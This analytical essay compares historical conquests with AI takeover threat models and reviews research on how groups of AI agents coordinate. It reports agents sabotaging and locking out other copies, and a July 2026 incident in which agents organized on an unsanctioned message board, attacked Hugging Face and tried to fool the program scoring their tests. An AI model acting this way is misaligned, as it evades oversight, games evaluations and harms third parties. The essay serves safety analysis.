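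Know-how in making weapons counts as equipment. One could still defend the original view by saying that China could not copy the organization of the American companies that built the F-22, and this has some support, since the Gillis themselves call the knowledge "organizational". But if we move know-how from equipment to organization whenever it proves hard to copy, equipment will always look easy to copy, and the claim becomes almost true by definition.

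So the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge predicts ease of copying much better than the distinction between equipment and organization. Nelson may still be right that social technologies are more often tacit, but we cannot tell from his four cases how much more often.

The line is blurry, because nearly everything a copier needs is partly tacit. De Gheyn's readers could learn the postures from his engravings, but princes still paid for instructors. It also matters how many people hold the tacit part. One experienced officer could carry the whole musket drill to another country in his head, and de Boigne more or less did. Russian trainers helped China assemble a Russian fighter, but at one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Russian ones. Nobody could have hired one person who knew how to fix that. (AI systems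 may be different, because a copy of one also contains what it has learned.)

Cost, motive and power also matter, however well a method is documented. A poor state may understand nuclear weapons but be unable to afford them. Ghazan's Iran had all the rules it needed to run the relay post, but they failed because powerful people gained by breaking them.

This suggests that some parts of the Mongols' organization were more likely than others to give them a lasting lead. Decimal units were an old idea on the steppe, and a rival could learn the scheme quickly. Commanders who had trained for years in the khan's bodyguard were much harder to reproduce, as were riders who had practiced a chisel attack together until they all knew when to turn.

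## Does the label change what past conquests suggest about AI takeover?

Kokotajlo's argument about the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese commanders who seized territory overseas in the early sixteenth century, is mostly about how large a lead a conqueror needs. Strayer's sentence about the Mongols is about the kind of lead they had, which he says was better organization and not better technology. Anyone drawing lessons about AI takeover from both has to distinguish the size of a lead from its kind, and the word "technology" makes that difficult.

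### The view Kokotajlo was answering

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo noted that people often assume a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. He called this the simple model. On this model, a new AI system that starts in a laboratory with little money and few other resources would need godlike intelligence or a godlike lead in technology to take over. If no AI project can get that far ahead of the others, it follows that no AI system will take over.

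He proposed a different model, in which conquest is largely diplomatic. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey him, partly by defeating his rivals and partly by becoming the Schelling point, the choice people settle on because each expects the others to. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings him allies for the next battle.

Suppose a force of 500 repeatedly beats armies five times its current size, and half of each defeated army joins it. It has 1,750 people after one victory and more than 260,000 after five. This growth depends on meeting rivals one at a time. If the first two had united, the 500 would have faced 11,250 people and presumably lost.

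A reader commenting on the talk pointed out that, in this model, once a lead is large enough to start the growth, the size of the conquest depends more on how much there is to conquer than on how large the lead was. The reader compared this to great fortunes, since the richest people are not a million times cleverer or luckier than the average person. If that is right, a huge conquest is not evidence of a huge lead.

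### Three conquests and a thought experiment

Hernán Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest, then took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520, and he returned the next year with a vast army of local allies. Francisco Pizarro told the Inca emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue, captured him and issued orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan the capture of the main ports around the Indian Ocean, and had largely carried out the plan by 1513.

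| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European troops | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | About 170 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Lead in equipment | Steel, horses, cannons, boats | Steel, horses, guns | Somewhat better ships, armor and cannons, though some enemies had more guns |
| Disease and civil war | Smallpox, from 1520 | Both, before he arrived | Neither |
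| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals and their forces | Important in many battles |

Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation. Armored soldiers could still die, and gunpowder was scarce. Arquebuses took two minutes to reload, so the Spanish mostly fought with swords.

To separate the effect of equipment from everything else, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and going home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

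If he is right, a lead in equipment was not sufficient, even with the know-how to operate it. But the thought experiment does not show that the equipment was unnecessary. With only Aztec weapons, Cortés and his men would probably have died in one of their early battles. The Spaniards also had an advantage that was neither equipment nor organization. They could claim to speak for a great king across the sea, whereas everyone would have known which town the local warriors came from and who their enemies were.

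Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill. The conquistadors made ambitious plans that worked, won allies, and judged well when they could break a promise. He thinks this skill came from experience, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. He doubts that they all happened to be brilliant, because so much talent is unlikely to have appeared in one small corner of Europe at one time.

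The broad definition of technology includes methods that one person can teach another. One such method was to seize a ruler who had agreed to receive you and then govern through him. Cortés did this first, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru, according to *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up post in which Kokotajlo graded predictions he had written down before reading a long history of both conquests. So at least part of what Kokotajlo calls cunning is technology under the broad definition, and none of it is under the narrow one.

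### Did disease win the wars?

Historians usually give several causes. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the commanders' boldness, firepower and horses, divisions within both empires, and contagious disease. Matthew Barnett, a critic whom Kokotajlo credits in a note to his essay, thought disease was the main cause and that technology and strategy mattered little.

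Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in the Portuguese case, and that it would not change the conclusion much anyway. If an epidemic destroyed 90 percent of an empire's strength, a force that had seemed to conquer a region 10,000 times as strong as itself would have conquered one 1,000 times as strong, which is still remarkable.

The second reply assumes that an empire loses strength in proportion to the people it loses. Barnett thought that a society that has lost nine in ten of its people hardly exists any more, because its chain of command has collapsed. If 90 percent of the people die and only a thousandth of the strength remains, the conqueror faces an opponent only ten times as strong as himself. The disagreement is therefore about whether organization survives a catastrophe.

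The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. Cortés had ruled through the emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, and the rebellion that drove him out began after his men massacred nobles at a festival while he was away. Smallpox also killed his allies, including some of their leaders. But in Peru the epidemic came first and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

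After reading the long history, Kokotajlo judged that Cortés would certainly have had more than a 10 percent chance of success without the disease, and possibly more than 50 percent. This is a weak result, since a 10 percent chance would mean that Cortés probably needed the epidemic. The history was also an old one, written by William Prescott in the nineteenth century. The title of Dyck's (2024) review of recent books on the conquest, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, suggests how much historians still want to escape his influence. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that he had read three big histories and that his original claims were correct, but he did not explain there what had convinced him.

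### Whose army was it?

Native allies are a more serious problem for the argument than disease. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) states that the Spanish invasion "would have been impossible" without them. The most important allies were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the Aztecs for decades and who saw a chance to overturn the existing order. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked Tenochtitlan was about 99 percent native warriors and roughly equal in number to the 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

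The 500 Spaniards faced several million Aztec subjects at the start of the campaign, but not in the battle that decided it. The conquest could also be described as a war among Mexican peoples in which one coalition had Spanish help. A small lead in equipment can easily decide a battle between equal armies, and on this account it doesn't have to explain how 1,000 men beat 100,000.

Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was a large part of how the conquests succeeded, and treats this as support for his view. He suggests that an AI takeover might be a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The first group would win, but by then the advisers would be the real rulers, using the humans who obeyed them against those who did not. On this account, the Tlaxcaltecs are a warning, because the Spanish gave them a favored status but broke the treaties with their allies and ended up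 ruling the whole region.

The Spanish were fighting among themselves too, so their eventual control of the coalition still needs explaining. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spanish divisions in the same way. He attributes this partly to cunning "but mostly other things", which he does not identify. That is a significant gap, because whether an AI system could end up ruling its human allies depends on those other things.

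### Steel, sails and failed expeditions

Some critics think the equipment gap was larger than Kokotajlo allows. At his talk, a questioner suggested that Spanish armor was a godlike advantage because Aztec weapons could not pierce it. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards switched to Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times.

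Guns seem to have mattered least. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) quotes the historian Matthew Restall, who writes that there were few cannons, that they were hard to move without roads, and that the damp often made powder useless. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first, then steel armor, steel weapons, guns and ships, though he wondered whether ships belonged higher. A shipbuilder in Cortés's party organized the construction of a small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and the siege might have failed without it.

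A reader of the essay argued that the real Portuguese advantage was their sails. Winds in the Indian Ocean blow from the southwest for half the year and from the northeast for the other half, so local merchants sailed with the season. Portuguese ships could sail upwind with triangular lateen sails, so they could move and supply their garrisons when others could not. Kokotajlo agreed that this made him more confident that technology was necessary. But he was puzzled that the Ottomans, who had fleets in both the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean, had not already introduced such a useful sail. He had also pointed out that Afonso fought many of his battles on land.

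The remaining objection is that Kokotajlo chose conquerors who succeeded. He replies that three such men from one small region and period are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also says he predicted a third example from the first two, and then found Afonso. That prediction is a poor test, because anyone who looks for a successful conqueror in an age of conquest will find one, and the men who failed are less famous.

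When asked about failures at the talk, the speaker estimated that between six and twelve parties had wandered through the Americas, found little and starved, and that attempts on India had probably failed too. The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that the centralized Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and jungle peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. So the Spanish did best against the most organized societies, perhaps because whoever held the emperor could use the whole chain of command beneath him. The organization that gave these empires an advantage over their neighbors may have been a weakness against Cortés.

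### Sharman's denial and Yudkowsky and Soares's gun

The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further than Strayer. In *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over other civilizations from the late fifteenth to the late eighteenth century. He says they expanded because disease struck the Americas, because they deferred to strong Asian and African states, and because those states cared mostly about land and left the sea to them. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that European expeditions overseas did not use the new tactics of European warfare, and lists local support and allies as another cause of expansion.

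The view Sharman attacks combines equipment and organization. According to Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak*, that view holds that guns and new fortresses forced rulers to build larger armies and bureaucracies, which gave Europe "technological and institutional advantages" over everyone else. Sharman denies that Europe had either kind of advantage. Strayer denies only that the Mongols had a lead in equipment, so "no superiority" is a much stronger claim in Sharman's book than in Strayer's textbook. The New York Journal of Books reviewer thought Sharman's book read like a refutation of Hoffman, who also counts organization but reaches the opposite conclusion.

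If Sharman is right, the conquistadors are a worse precedent for Kokotajlo's purpose. Luck with disease explains some of the success in the Americas that Kokotajlo credits to cunning, and the Portuguese held only footholds at the edges of the Indian Ocean. An outsider can gain a foothold by deferring to stronger powers, but on Sharman's account the Portuguese did not rule those powers. Sharman probably goes too far in denying European dominance at the end of his period, since by the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state and a navy none of them could match.

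Kokotajlo responds to the related objection that Spain took generations to control most of its new subjects. He argues that a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences come much later. This fits a definition of AI takeover as lasting control, and it means the important question is how long people would have to react.

The Aztecs also appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they claim that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. I'd Rather Be Writing's *book review if anyone builds it everyone dies* reports their argument that we cannot picture the technology a superintelligence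 would use against us, just as an Aztec warrior could not have understood a gun, which would have seemed "a stick where they point it at you and you die".

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs to argue that the attacker's equipment may be unimaginable, whereas Kokotajlo uses them to argue that it can be ordinary. Both could be true of different AI systems. But the history supports Kokotajlo better, since guns did little to defeat the Aztecs, who learned quickly what Spanish weapons could do. Kokotajlo says they never mastered the pike, which he thinks would have been their best way of stopping the Spanish. A pike is only a long pole with a point, but a line of men has to learn to stand together behind their pikes while horses charge.

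### Where the meaning shifts

Someone who applies the Mongol textbook's account to AI takeover might argue that, since the Mongols conquered most of Asia without technological superiority, a conqueror does not need it. They might then conclude that an AI system could take over without being much more capable than its opponents.

The argument seems to work only if "technology" means equipment in the first sentence and everything useful in the third. Under the narrow definition, the first sentence is roughly true of the early conquests, and the second follows from it. The third does not follow, because it is about capability of every kind. All that follows is that an AI system might take over with equipment no better than its opponents'. Under the broad definition, the first sentence is false, because the Mongols had a considerable lead in organizing an army, so nothing follows about what a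 conqueror doesn't need.

Suppose the Mongols and their enemies each scored 1 for equipment, while the Mongols scored 5 for organization and their enemies 1. The Mongols then had a fivefold lead in technology if organization counts as technology, and no lead if it doesn't. Their lead in overall capability is fivefold either way. An AI system that won in the same way would need a similar lead, whatever we called it.

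This shift in meaning can also make people feel safer than they should. Someone could argue that AI systems cannot conquer anyone because successful conquerors have almost always had superior technology and AI systems have no superior weapons. In the claim about conquerors, "technology" includes drill and supply, but in the claim about AI it means only weapons. The evidence supports this argument no better than it supports the alarming one.

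Kokotajlo makes neither mistake. He counts technology as one cause of the Spanish victories, and he limits his claim that an AI takeover might need no new technologies to "physical" ones. His description of the conquistadors' lead as modest is less well supported. In the discussion of his talk, he said that from a list of their assets he would have expected them to beat a force about ten times their size, and they defeated empires some 10,000 times their size. Allies can account for much of that gap, so it doesn't prove that the lead was large. But a list of assets mostly records equipment, so it would miss what he thinks explains their success.

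The Spanish lead in experience of this kind of encounter may have been large. Kokotajlo calls the Spanish only somewhat more cunning than their opponents, but he also found that the Incas knew nothing of the conquest of Mexico, while Pizarro had talked to Cortés. The claim that a small lead was enough is therefore well supported if it refers to equipment, but much less so if it refers to everything that mattered.

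### What the label does affect

The label does not change what happened in Mexico or Mongolia, or how large an advantage each winner had. But it can affect how people use these cases, including which abilities evaluators watch for when they test AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

Kokotajlo lists software that might be enough for a takeover: programs for flying military drones, aiming missile defenses, conducting cyberwarfare and analyzing intelligence, plus "excellent propaganda and persuasion". Most of these make existing machines work better, so they count as equipment even under the narrow definition. In the talk he added aim assistance for rifles, such as a camera that fires the gun only when the bullet will hit, and coordination technologies for soldiers.

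An evaluator who looked for "dangerous technology" in the narrow sense of equipment might leave out persuasion, deciding which faction to support, and dividing a task among a thousand copies of the same system. Researchers have, however, begun to measure how well AI agents work together. If the evaluator instead asked what could give a system a large capability edge, the list would be the same under either definition of technology. Leaving the word "technology" out of the test plan is probably safest.

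The label also affects estimates of how quickly a takeover could happen. New equipment has to be manufactured, which takes many years for the hardest kinds, such as China's stealth fighter. Someone who thinks a takeover requires technological superiority in the narrow sense will therefore expect a long warning, because other people can see the factories, test sites and purchases of materials. A better way of coordinating agents needs none of these. Human armies still need time to train, but an AI system can transfer what one copy has learned directly to the others, so it could improve its organization much faster than a khan's officers improved theirs.

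Factories would still matter, however. Cortés relied mostly on allies and inherited methods, but he still had to build boats for the siege, with his own shipbuilder and local materials. An AI system that used only existing equipment would have to get control of it, and most of it belongs to governments and companies that would notice if it went missing. How much warning they would have depends on whether the system seized machines or persuaded their owners to use them on its behalf.

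Defenders can respond differently to technological and organizational leads. It is easier to forbid people to own an object than to forbid a method. According to World History Encyclopedia, steel swords gave the Spanish a vital advantage, so they allowed no native American in their territory to own one. A government can similarly control exports of computer chips, but it can seize little when the advantage is a good way of dividing work. However, defenders who learn about a method can adopt it without a factory if it is easy to write down and they have capable AI systems of their own.

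Defenders also have to learn in time. The Aztecs understood cannons, boats and night attacks fairly soon, but, according to Kokotajlo's follow-up post, they learned only by losing battles. A warning from Hispaniola, the island where the Spanish had settled decades earlier, might have helped them more than any single weapon.

Finally, the label affects the reference class, the set of past cases that someone uses to judge how likely a new one is. Suppose that in twenty conquests the winner had better equipment in eight, only better organization in nine, and neither in three. Under the narrow definition, twelve of the twenty, or 60 percent, were won without technological superiority. Under the broad one, only three were, or 15 percent. A forecaster who saw the 60 percent figure but assumed the broad definition would be four times too confident that an AI system could take over without technological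 superiority.

The nine conquests won by organization alone bear on whether an AI system could take over without new weapons. Only the other three bear on whether it could do so with no lead at all. The early Mongol wars probably belong among the nine. Mexico and Peru belong among the eight because the Spanish had steel and horses, so they don't show that a conqueror can do without better equipment, although people sometimes remember them that way. The Portuguese ports are harder to place, since Kokotajlo credits Afonso with somewhat better ships and cannons, while Sharman thinks the sea was nearly uncontested.

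All twenty cases are also successes. To estimate how often a technological or organizational lead is enough for conquest, a forecaster would have to add the expeditions that starved and the peoples who stayed unconquered, but the records of these are much worse.

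## What organizational advantages do AI systems have so far?

To win by organization alone, an AI system would need many copies or agents that worked together much better than people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a collective superintelligence made up of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. No member has to be cleverer than a person, so Bostrom counts a better way of organizing minds as greater intelligence.

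AISafety.info explains that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence today. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, for example, because the work splits into pieces that individual people can do in parallel. But Bostrom's definition requires a system to outperform the best that already exists, so no present company qualifies.

A company's intelligence also goes mostly into its procedures. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, uses the example of someone taking chewing gum from a Target store. The store reacts about as fast as one person would, but no more intelligently, because the company did its planning months or years earlier, when it made its rules and hired a guard. Military doctrine works the same way, with the risk that the French ran in 1940. A group of AI agents might be able to revise its procedures during the event,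 which large human organizations rarely manage.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied a similar idea to business in a January 2025 essay on fully automated firms, in which AIs are both the workers and the managers. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his complaint that people think about how smart individual models will be and overlook the advantages of being digital. A firm with one excellent AI engineer could run a thousand identical copies of it and share what one copy learned with the rest. Copies of the chief executive could also read every report, so the firm could supervise its workers without the layers of officers that the Mongols needed.

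### An organization in a file

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps. Groups of agents already have organizational methods, which are mostly software. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes teams in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A lead agent creates the team, a shared list records which tasks have to wait for others, and a mailbox carries messages between members. An agent that finishes one task can claim the next. Anyone who installs the program gets these methods with it, whereas the German princes who wanted the Dutch musket drill had to hire instructors.

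This makes it hard to say whether such a method is equipment or organization. A program that divides work among fifty agents is know-how for operating machines, which counts as equipment even under the narrow definition of technology. But it also groups, commands and coordinates, as decimal units did. A historian who followed the narrow definition strictly would have to call a task list technology when fifty programs use it and an organizational innovation when fifty people do.

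The boundary between a team and an individual is also less firm for software. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) converts a team of agents into one agent with a library of skills. The single agent performed about as well as the team while using many fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, which usually determine its cost. An agent with too many skills chooses the wrong ones, especially when several are similar, though sorting them into a hierarchy helps. So a programmer can package the same ability as an organization or as one agent's skills, depending on which is cheaper.

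Copying AI agents' methods also works differently, because so far those methods have mostly been written down rather than tacit. According to *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, the instructions for Anthropic's research tool name the agents' roles and specify how many to launch. Epoch AI expects agents to rely less on written methods as developers train models to coordinate and to decide for themselves how many helpers a task needs.

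The method would then be tacit, because it would exist only in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), where nobody could read it as a list of rules. But anyone with the weights could copy it exactly within minutes, while a rival without them could imitate only its results. No human army has had a method that was both so easy for it to reproduce and so hard for others to learn.

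### When a team beats one agent

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on its internal research test. The team did especially well on questions that need many separate searches, such as finding all the board members of a group of companies. But Epoch AI points out that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the organization and how much from the extra computing.

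The effects of a larger token budget and of dividing the work are hard to separate because a single agent would have to keep all of those tokens in view at once, and Epoch AI says current models cannot do that well. Dividing the work makes the larger budget useful, which is another case of complementarity.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed most of this difference by giving teams and single agents the same total number of steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns and checks the work, while in a decentralized team the agents discuss the problem until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the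 other agents talk to one another.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Weakest team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |
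| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and structures, the average change was −0.3 percent. Teams did best when the work split naturally. In the financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation while others read company filings or studied the effects on operations, and the lead then combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the blocks and built the object in three turns. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every member could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

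Independent teams came last on five of the six tasks, so running more agents did not help much by itself. Supervision helped contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors in independent teams spread until they created about 17 times as much extra work as in a single agent, compared with about 4 times in centralized teams, though the difference in how often tasks failed was much smaller. But centralized teams needed almost four times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well, so supervision took more computation than Patel expects.

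Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could succeed on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Organization may therefore matter less on the same tasks as models improve, but better models also get harder tasks, on which a single agent will again fail more often. The experiment tested only models from 2025 or earlier and teams of at most four agents. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance on data it was not fitted to, though it correctly chose the best structure for 87 percent of new cases.

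*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises as agents join a team, peaks and then falls. On logical reasoning, where one inconsistent step can spoil the argument, accuracy fell by 27 percent when a team using one of Meta's models grew from one agent to eight. Token use also grew with the square of the number of agents. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, eight agents do 56 readings in each round and eighty do 6,320. The Mongols avoided this problem by organizing their armies in decimal units.

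These scores don't measure time. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's claim that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. In a conflict, a team that reached the same answer in a tenth of the time could have a large advantage even if it cost more.

### Forty-five agents and one forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested newer models in larger groups. In one experiment, 45 agents with the same instructions looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They could coordinate through a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. Agents based on the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on a part of the code assigned in advance, found 21 using 6.5 million.

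The coordinating group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of those flaws were in places where nobody had told the independent agents to look. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage came mainly from deciding where to search, and a better assignment might have given the independent agents the same advantage. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

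The agents in the forum also made their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialization will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. That is plausible, but the figures don't yet show it.

Finding flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake does not ruin another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups had assigned roles, some had one agent as chief executive, and others organized themselves. The type of organization made little difference, and all the games were bad.

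The models differed more in how they handled shared code. With 80 agents, the two oldest models proposed about 900 changes each but merged few of them into the game, often because the changes conflicted. Two later models avoided conflicts mostly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only the newest model, Sonnet 5, completed most of its changes while its agents shared files. The choice of model mattered more than the written instructions, which gives some support to Epoch AI's view that coordination will come from training.

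### Copies make the same mistakes

Identical copies, which Patel treats as an advantage, can also be a weakness. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents started separate lines of work under the same name. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it so many requests that in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. People would probably have tried different things, and some would have waited.

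AI agents also don't automatically share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents had supported the wrong choice, but each agent also had information the others lacked, and together these facts pointed to the right choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups based on Mythos 5, a later model, were right about 85 percent of the time, while groups based on the other models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time. Human groups make the same mistake because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

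Patel's argument is strongest when copies can exchange everything they know. These agents had to talk to each other, and Anthropic says that passing on what an agent knows takes about as much work as acting on it. Developers can give every copy new knowledge by updating the model's weights, but that takes further training, so a group that is already running has to rely on messages.

Copies of the same model do not necessarily cooperate when they have different instructions. In a third experiment, Anthropic gave three copies the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies assumed that the others were deliberately interfering and sabotaged one another's work. For each of the two oldest models, most of the 120 runs ended with one agent locking out the rest or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended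 in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force.

Anthropic thinks agents lack "equivalent social technologies" to the reputations, courts and peer review that help people decide whom to trust. Nelson uses "social technologies" in a similar sense. An agent usually has no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers it. Anthropic also concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence in individual agents. Its results on this are mixed, since later models were better at sharing facts and making peace, but Mythos-class models were also better at locking others out first.

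### The agents that organized themselves

The most dramatic evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the AI company OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

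The agents divided the work among themselves. One became an important coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed parts of their work to others. They agreed on signals for stopping or vetoing an action and for marking who was responsible for a shared tool. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the group, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tests. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

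How much the organization achieved is less clear. The group was mainly trying to find a general way to fool the program that scored its tests, and had not found one by the end of the period METR studied. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the group, and some of it broke down into conflict. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts, so its counts are approximate.

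Many agents on the message board had impossible tasks and therefore wanted the same thing, while Anthropic gave the three agents in its rewriting experiment incompatible goals. Agents seem to organize more easily when their goals already agree, which is also true of people. Patel's automated firm would need a way to keep thousands of copies working toward the same goal when their tasks conflict.

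Nobody had designed the way the agents organized themselves on the message board. METR reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May, so they may have learned some of their ways of organizing there. If so, a developer could unintentionally create an organizational ability and learn of it only when agents used it.

### Why faster coding has not meant much more software

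Even well-organized agents usually work inside human institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these institutions limit how quickly AI can change the world. Inventing a method may be fast, but firms still have to build products around it, learn to trust it and change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners redesigned them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades too, even if models improve quickly.

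Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used the full set of tools, including agents that work on their own, produced about seventeen times as many lines of code and saved 180 percent more sets of changes, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to publish.

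They measure the bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Their estimate of 0.25 is low, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Suppose a release depends equally on code, X, and human effort, H, and both start at 1. Their kind of formula then gives an output of (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights would set some limit.

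The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps might be poor, or customers might need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study mostly covers public projects, leaves out software that companies make for their own use, and measures quality only indirectly. It also can't show what would happen if agents took over reviewing.

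Demirer and colleagues studied people who had to approve what the AI produced. An AI system trying to take power would skip that approval, and in July the agents acted on the message board without anyone reviewing it first. Such a system would still need machines and people's cooperation, but the study is a good reason to expect slow economic change and a weaker reason to expect slow change in a conflict.

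### What the safety frameworks track

AI developers publish frameworks describing which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and lists other abilities as research areas, including working alone for long periods and self-replication. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, AI research and the reasoning a model might use to escape human control. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, and automated research.

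None of these versions treated coordination among agents as a dangerous capability of its own, though some of their categories could include it indirectly. If a developer tests a model's cyber ability by running a team of agents, the result counts as a cyber result. Sabotage by a model might also involve many copies. But a developer could satisfy all three frameworks on paper without measuring how much more a hundred copies can do than one.

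There is a reasonable argument for leaving coordination out of the frameworks. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists OpenAI's five criteria: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. Coordination is measurable, as the experiments above show, but it is not obviously severe by itself, since a group that plans a conference well is harmless. Coordination becomes dangerous by multiplying some other ability, and the frameworks already track several of those.

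That argument works only if the tests for the other abilities use groups. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that probably no single agent could have reached, which suggests that testing them one at a time would have underestimated the group. Testing a single team would not be enough either, because Kim and colleagues found that the same models could do much better or much worse depending on how they were organized. Evaluators would need to try several group structures and sizes for each dangerous ability and report the best result. This would take more work than testing one agent, but discovering the ability during an attack would be much worse.

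The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the framework's highest threshold for cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The threshold concerns what one model can do in cybersecurity, although about 700 agents carried out the July attack.
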